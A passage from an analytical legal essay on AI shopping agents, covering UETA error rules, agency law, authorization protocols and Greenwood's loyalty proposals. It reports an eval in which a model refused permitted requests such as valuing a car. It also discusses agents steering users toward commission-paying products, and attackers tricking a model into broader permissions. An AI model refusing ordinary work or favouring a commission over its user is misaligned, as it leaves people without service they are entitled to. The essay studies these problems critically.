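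In Greenwood and Stern's example, a customer needs to attend a conference in Paris, Texas, and the AI agent books a trip to Paris, France. The customer can probably meet the first two requirements, because they assumed the booking was for the right city and the trip is useless for the conference. Whether they bear the risk of the mistake is harder to decide. Under section 154 of the Restatement, a person bears the risk if the parties' agreement assigns it to them, if they knew their knowledge was limited but went ahead anyway, or if a court finds it reasonable to assign it to them. A French hotel could argue that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes and that the customer chose to use one. Greenwood and Stern raise the same possibility and leave it open.

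Whether the hotel knew or had reason to know of the mistake may well decide the case. A normal booking at a normal price gives the hotel no reason to suspect a mistake, and such a contract is hard to call unconscionable. Greenwood and Stern then suppose that the AI agent leaves a note saying the guest is coming for a cryptocurrency conference in Paris, Texas. A receptionist who read the note would have reason to know of the mistake. If only a booking system processed it, the hotel might say that nobody knew. But that is a weak excuse for a business that lets software handle its messages, and under UETA a business can receive a message that no individual has seen.

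The same test applies to the mugs. A shop that normally sells one or two at a time has some reason to question an order for 100 mugs shipped to a home address, while a shop that supplies offices has less.

Greenwood and Stern also ask whether the provider's disclaimer could put the risk on the customer. They answer that section 10(2) overrides disclaimers, but this is true only where the section applies. The disclaimer shouldn't have much effect between the customer and the hotel, because the hotel isn't a party to it. It matters more if the customer asks the provider to cover the loss. Paragraph (4) doesn't help the customer in that case, because it preserves the right to avoid a record and the law of mistake, and neither requires a provider to compensate anyone. Proskauer found that developers of early AI devices disclaimed responsibility in their terms and also asked users to indemnify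 them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that terms putting all the responsibility on users could be unenforceable as unconscionable.

### What confirmation costs

Asking the user to confirm each purchase would prevent many of these disputes, but it would also remove much of the reason to have an AI agent, since someone who must check every order might as well place it themselves. Greenwood and Stern recognize this difficulty and ask whether any purchase by an AI agent should count as final before the user has had a chance to review it, and how long the review period should last.

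Kesselman and Greenwood built a small demonstration of one compromise. Their software simulates a seller with a product catalog and an AI agent that has a wallet and places random orders. About 10% of the agent's orders go on hold until a person approves them. An optional setting makes about 10% of orders fail, so a person can practice reversing them from a dashboard. Both the seller and the agent can keep logs. The holds correspond to section 10's "prevention" of errors, and the reversals correspond to "correction".

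The demonstration shows how these pieces could fit together, but not that they catch real mistakes. The agent orders at random instead of interpreting anyone's instructions, so it can't misread any. Holding orders at random is also a poor way to find errors, since an order for 100 mugs would have about a nine in ten chance of going through without approval. The developers described the project as a work in progress and listed better detection as a future addition.

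It makes more sense to hold the orders that could do the most damage. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin advises providers and merchants to define the AI agent's authority by type of purchase, amount, merchant and timing, and to require approval for higher-risk transactions. It also recommends keeping a record of what the consumer reviewed and authorized, since a checkbox alone isn't enough. A $50 threshold would let an order for one mug through and stop the order for 100 mugs. But a spending threshold would not catch a reasonably priced hotel in the wrong city if the user had allowed enough money for a hotel.

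*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues more optimistically that online shops' logins and payment checks act as a second barrier when an AI agent misjudges its authority. For instance, a purchase above the user's credit limit would fail. The paper concludes that current practices "appear robust". That may be right for orders the user can't pay for, but many people's credit limits would allow a mistaken order for $2,000 worth of mugs.

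Another option is to let the user cancel for a period after the purchase. This fits the words "prevention or correction" in section 10(2), and it lets the AI agent work without interruption. But the merchant has to delay shipping or accept more returns, and a cancellation period doesn't work well for stocks or irreversible payments.

The argument about ratification also depends on the kind of confirmation. Ratification comes after an unauthorized act and usually requires knowledge of the important facts. A user who sees "100 mugs, $2,000" and clicks "buy" has authorized the purchase in advance, so the merchant hardly needs to argue ratification. If the purchase was unauthorized, a user who keeps the mugs after seeing the receipt may well have ratified it. An unopened notification is much weaker evidence of ratification. Proskauer expects that people who grow used to their AI tools may approve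 purchases without checking them carefully. Confirmation would then still protect the companies but do less for the user.

### After the money has moved

A user with 100 unwanted mugs will probably try the merchant's return policy or the card company before considering UETA. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the merchant can bear the loss from a disputed card payment unless it can prove that the cardholder authorized the payment. Merchants have no accepted way to prove this for AI agents yet, and the firm expects many of them to block such payments with their existing fraud controls.

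If the payment came straight from a bank account, a consumer might claim that the transfer was unauthorized under Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic transfers. But Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that the consumer would have to show that they received no benefit, which could be difficult if a hundred mugs have been delivered to their home.

A company can promise its customers more protection than the statute provides. American Express announced that it would protect eligible customers against "charges related to AI agent error" when they use specified AI agents, according to CBS News. Section 10(2) seems not to cover such errors.

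McCormack and Hoffman doubt that the market will solve these problems on its own. The American Arbitration Association summarizes their 2026 paper as predicting that courts will apply doctrines not designed for autonomous AI agents, with costly and unpredictable results. They want the companies building these systems to help create the missing legal infrastructure before that happens. The association provides arbitration, so it has a stake in how these disputes are resolved, but the uncertainty about section 10 partly supports their prediction. Greenwood may be right that a statute on electronic mistakes already exists, but that uncertainty means users and merchants still can't tell who would win under it.

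The problem is worse when one error affects many transactions, because Section 10 applies to each record separately. If a software update made an AI agent multiply quantities by 100, each user would have to notify each merchant promptly and return the goods, even though the provider caused every error. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) reports a podcast interview in which the two discussed class actions over a single error repeated across thousands or even millions of transactions.

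They also discussed how hard it is to prove what an AI agent agreed to. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* proposes a standard in which the agent retrieves the terms before it commits, and a digital fingerprint of them is recorded with the payment. Each side keeps a copy of the terms, and the transaction needs no extra step. This would help with a dispute over a hidden arbitration clause, but to show that they asked for one mug, the user would need a reliable record of their instruction.

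## What Greenwood would add to the statutes

UETA can hold a user to what an AI agent buys, but it doesn't require the agent to put the user's interests first. Suppose Bob asks his AI agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. The agent recommends the model whose maker pays the agent's provider the highest commission, and Bob buys it. Greenwood uses this example in Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, his account of an April 2025 workshop at Stanford Law School. Section 10 of UETA is unlikely to help Bob, because he got the dishwasher he ordered and nobody entered the wrong quantity or misread his request.

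Greenwood first looked to agency law to fill this gap. By 2026 he was relying more on specific promises that providers could make in their contracts.

### The provider as legal agent

Under agency law, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal has expressly or implicitly asked for. Greenwood and Stern give the example of a manager in charge of a whiskey bar's menu who orders mocktail supplies for January.

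Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent is authorized, even if the principal never approved the deal. In their example, the manager tells a distributor that she can sign for new products. Her claim alone isn't quite enough under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of the subject, because the distributor's belief has to come from something the principal said or did. The bar's owner, who is the principal here, might have done enough by making her the manager.

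The difference matters for the $180 running shoes that an AI agent bought despite a $120 limit. If the provider is the user's legal agent, it had no actual authority to spend $180. But the merchant never saw the limit and might argue that the user created apparent authority by giving the provider a working account and a card. If that argument succeeds, the user has to pay for the shoes but may have a claim against the provider for ignoring instructions, a claim that UETA alone does not give the user.

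A legal agent also owes the principal fiduciary duties, which include avoiding conflicts of interest. If Bob's provider were his legal agent, it couldn't secretly take a commission for steering him to a particular dishwasher.

Greenwood and Stern say only that this relationship "may exist". A court would look at how the customer set up the AI agent and what terms they accepted, among other things. Across their series, they describe four positions a provider could take:

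- **Legal agent.** The provider accepts the role in its terms. It takes on demanding duties but may win customers' trust. Greenwood and Stern had already seen some providers' terms that did this.
- **Independent contractor.** The provider tries to limit its duties to those in the contract.
- **Infrastructure.** The provider maintains that the user takes every action and that it only supplies the software and access.
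- **Third party.** Another company becomes the customer's legal agent, much as a "merchant of record" accepts some liability for goods that someone else makes or sells.

Courts look at the actual relationship, not just the label in the contract, and someone can be both an independent contractor and a legal agent, as many real estate brokers are. So Greenwood and Stern advise providers to choose the contractor route only if it fits how customers use the product. The infrastructure position looks hardest to defend for a company that advertises an assistant to do your shopping, although a similar argument recently succeeded in court under a different law.

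### Whose identity the agent uses

Greenwood's Consumer Reports post compares three ways to design an AI agent for consumers. They differ in how the agent identifies itself to a merchant, which affects who is responsible for what the agent does.

| Design | How the agent deals with the merchant | Who is answerable | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full authentication | Uses the user's own login | Unclear: the user, the provider or the merchant | Exposes the user's accounts and data |
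| Intermediary | Acts under its own identity, with permissions from the user | The provider, as the user's legal agent | The industry must agree on shared protocols |
| Decentralized identity | Presents digital credentials that the user controls | Greenwood doesn't say | Merchants and others must adopt new technology |

Full authentication works with today's websites, so Greenwood considers it practical for basic tasks. He thinks liability is much clearer with the intermediary design. This seems right, but a separate login doesn't make a provider the user's legal agent. The provider must also agree to act for the user and under the user's control, and it may disclaim this in its terms.

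Amazon's suit against Perplexity tests the first design. Perplexity's Comet assistant works inside the user's own Amazon account. According to the law firm Shumaker, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity chose not to send a "user-agent string", a short label that would have let Amazon detect and block the AI agent.

On March 9, 2026, the trial judge found that Amazon was likely to win. She reasoned that a user's permission did not amount to Amazon's authorization, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains. The Ninth Circuit vacated her injunction in August. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its August ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

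A user's permission has been enough for Comet so far, but the appeals court did not decide whether users can authorize an outsider to enter a merchant's site, because it found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon can still restrict AI agents through its terms of service.

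The ruling gives providers an incentive to build agents that work through the user's browser and account, because it protects those agents, although Greenwood warns that this design carries significant security risks. An intermediary that contacts Amazon from its own servers might not be protected, and would then need Amazon's permission. An agent that identifies itself honestly is also easier to block.

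### Proof of what the user authorized

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, which Greenwood co-wrote, works out how an agent could prove whom it acts for. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". It uses tokens, which are small digitally signed records:

1. The user logs in with an identity provider, such as Google. The identity provider issues an ID token with information about the user, just as it does for an ordinary login.
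2. The user registers the AI agent with the identity provider, or the agent's vendor does this automatically. The agent gets a token of its own, which identifies it and can describe its abilities and limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens and authorizes the agent to act. It can set limits on what the agent may do and should say when the permission expires.
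4. The agent presents its credentials to the merchant, who checks them with the identity provider.

The merchant can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, identify the person the agent acts for, and check whether that person has allowed the action. In the shoe example, the merchant could see the $120 limit before accepting an order for $180.

Users could state their limits in plain language. A language model would translate these limits into strict rules, which ordinary software would enforce once the user approved them. The paper recommends restricting the resources an agent can reach, such as accounts, files and websites, because these are easier to list than every task it might perform.

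The paper calls this chain of authority "the digital equivalent of an agreed-upon security procedure", borrowing UETA's term. The comparison is reasonable, but section 10 would protect the user on this basis only if the merchant had agreed to check the tokens.

Better proof can also hurt the user. A user who signed a permission for an agent to spend $2,500 on kitchenware will find it hard to deny that the agent had authority to order 100 mugs for $2,000.

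The paper lists other drawbacks. Users may have to authorize the agent separately at each service. The identity provider can track which services the agent visits, although a version based on decentralized credentials would reduce this tracking. The model may mistranslate a user's instructions, or an attacker may trick it into accepting broader permissions.

Payment protocols have since adopted signed authorization. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in 2025, includes an "Intent Mandate", a signed record of what the user wants the agent to buy. Greenwood credits it as an inspiration for the authorization file in his 2026 work. At present, the limits on the agent are only instructions in the model's prompt. Greenwood suggests connecting the file to protocols like AP2 so that software can verify the user's authorization at purchase.

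### Terms that software can read

In March 2025, Greenwood and Stern proposed several "legal hacks" to build safeguards into AI agents. They want websites to publish their terms in a format that software can read, and to notify agents when the terms change. A site could start by putting its terms in LLMS.txt, a plain-text file that some businesses already provide for language models. Before each purchase, the agent would check its plan against the terms and, if they conflicted, change the plan or ask a person. A shared library of standard terms, similar to Creative Commons licenses, would leave agents fewer unfamiliar contracts to interpret.

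This could work well for clear rules, such as a ban on AI agents or a no-refund policy that the user has said they won't accept. It would help less with vague terms, and Greenwood and Stern acknowledge that many terms are long and ambiguous. They don't discuss one side effect. If the user's agent read an arbitration clause, compared it with the user's preferences and went ahead, the merchant would have a better argument that the user had agreed to it.

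They discuss the risk that an agent explaining contract terms to users could be practicing law without a license. They propose designing the checks mainly for the provider's benefit and having the agent tell users only about business restrictions or options. That may reduce the provider's legal risk, but users could lose the explanation they most need.

Their last proposal uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A buyer could prove that they are over 21, for example, without disclosing their date of birth. Greenwood and Stern hope that an agent could use the personal information needed for a purchase without the agent, the platform or anyone else seeing it. This is too broad because proofs can replace only some information. A shop still needs the buyer's address to deliver mugs.

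### Loyalty as a contract term

Bob's agent could have a signed mandate, obey every limit and read all the terms, and still choose the dishwasher that pays the highest commission. The Loyal Agents initiative is meant to deal with this problem. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes it as a joint project with Consumer Reports that plans to create a neutral service for rating AI agents on their performance and on duties such as care and loyalty. Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* is an early version of such a test.

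For the report, Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on April 19, 2026. No provider accepted fiduciary duties. The terms put the risk on users through accuracy warnings, disclaimers and limits on liability. Anthropic's limit was $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever was greater, and Google's was $200 or the last twelve months' fees. For someone using a free account, either limit would cover only a small part of $2,000 worth of mugs.

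Greenwood writes in his introduction that providers "routinely disclaim agency relationships", but he found no express denial in the four sets of consumer terms he surveyed. A consumer could therefore still argue that the facts made the provider a legal agent. Greenwood did find express denials in OpenAI's and xAI's business terms. The survey covers general-purpose assistants, so it doesn't contradict Greenwood and Stern's observation that some providers of transactional agents accept the role of legal agent.

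Rather than wait for courts to decide, Greenwood proposes "Observable Contractual Loyalty", in which the contract lists specific, testable duties. One such duty is to disclose when a vendor's payment has influenced a recommendation. A separate file records the user's preferences and limits, such as approved vendors and a maximum of $200 per purchase. A company that builds an AI agent on another company's model can accept these duties even if the model's developer does not.

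To test the idea, he gave the contract's duties and the user's limits to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as part of its instructions. The model then answered 47 requests, 40 from consumers and seven from businesses. Seven rule-based checks and a judge based on a second model, gpt-4o, scored the answers. In the April 2026 run:

- The judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer answers and all seven business answers.
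- All 47 answers passed the check based on Greenwood's reading of section 10, which looks for a chance to confirm or correct a purchase.
- All seven failures were refusals of requests that the agent should have carried out. When a user asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, it answered that this was outside its authorization. It also refused to recommend a restaurant.

Greenwood concludes that a prompt full of duties and limits can make an agent too cautious to be useful. The refusals support this, at least for this model. The test provides much less evidence about loyalty, because its check for conflicts of interest applied to only three of the 47 scenarios, all of which the model passed. The perfect score on confirmation is also less impressive than it looks, because the check passed answers that involved no transaction, such as the refusal to value the Honda.

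The model only wrote answers and never bought anything. Greenwood notes that he chose the scenarios to test particular duties. He also notes that he has not measured how much the judge's scores vary, and that the test does not cover long conversations or attempts to manipulate the agent. He presents the scores as a baseline, not as proof that any product is loyal.

His report also recommends that providers accept a narrow agency clause, especially when they serve professionals. He takes the idea from companies that sell software to law firms. Under *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 appeals court decision, attorney-client privilege can cover an outside accountant who helps a lawyer give legal advice. Software companies that want law firms' business therefore often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent. Greenwood thinks providers of AI agents could offer something similar to any customer,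 perhaps at a higher price. The clause would cover defined tasks, with spending limits, confirmation steps and records of what the agent did.

He argues that this could be safer for providers than denying agency altogether, since a court might reject the denial and impose broader duties than they expected. That is a good argument for a provider that fears such a ruling. But consumers have less power to demand the clause. A law firm can refuse to buy software without it, while Bob will probably click "accept" and is unlikely to sue over a dishwasher. A provider that writes its own list of duties could also leave out the one about commissions. Public tests and ratings would make such omissions easier to notice.

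### Whether an AI agent can be loyal

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, warns that the word "agent" misleads people into thinking the software owes them loyalty. In one example, a traveler tells Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The agent may be helpful, but if it is anyone's agent, it is the airline's, and the traveler is the other party to the deal.

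The paper questions whether any AI agent can give a user undivided loyalty. The companies that train, host and adapt the model all influence its behavior, and developers' instructions override users' for safety reasons. An agent that served only its user would obey illegal or harmful orders. The threat of liability can't deter software, which has no money or reputation to lose. The paper treats the provider as the only plausible legal agent and proposes making it fully responsible for what the AI agent does, but warns that providers can use their terms to limit their duties and customers' remedies.

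This objection is strong against any promise of complete loyalty but weaker against Greenwood's 2026 proposal, which covers only listed duties. A human broker who refuses to break the law for a client isn't disloyal, and the same goes for an AI agent with safety rules. Bob's problem, by contrast, is a rule that promotes someone else's sales. Still, a company that advertises a "loyal agent" while accepting only a few narrow duties could add to the confusion the paper describes.

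Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also reject treating software like a human agent. They use agency law to identify harms, then look for technical ways to prevent them. One is the API, an interface through which one program makes requests of another. They argue that APIs and other ordinary parts of online commerce already limit what a rogue AI agent can do, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents.

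That argument works best when the agent has to use an API. Comet navigates Amazon's ordinary web pages using screenshots, so restrictions in an API wouldn't stop it. An API also couldn't detect whether an agent chose a dishwasher for Bob's benefit or for a commission.

Desai and Riedl recognize that technical limits leave this gap. They find that computer science has no counterpart to the duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include these duties when they train models to follow human values. They also want AI agents to explain their actions in ways that help users prevent or reverse mistakes. These proposals are compatible with Greenwood's approach. Better training might make Bob's agent less likely to favor the commission, and a contract could give Bob a claim against the provider if the agent favored it anyway.
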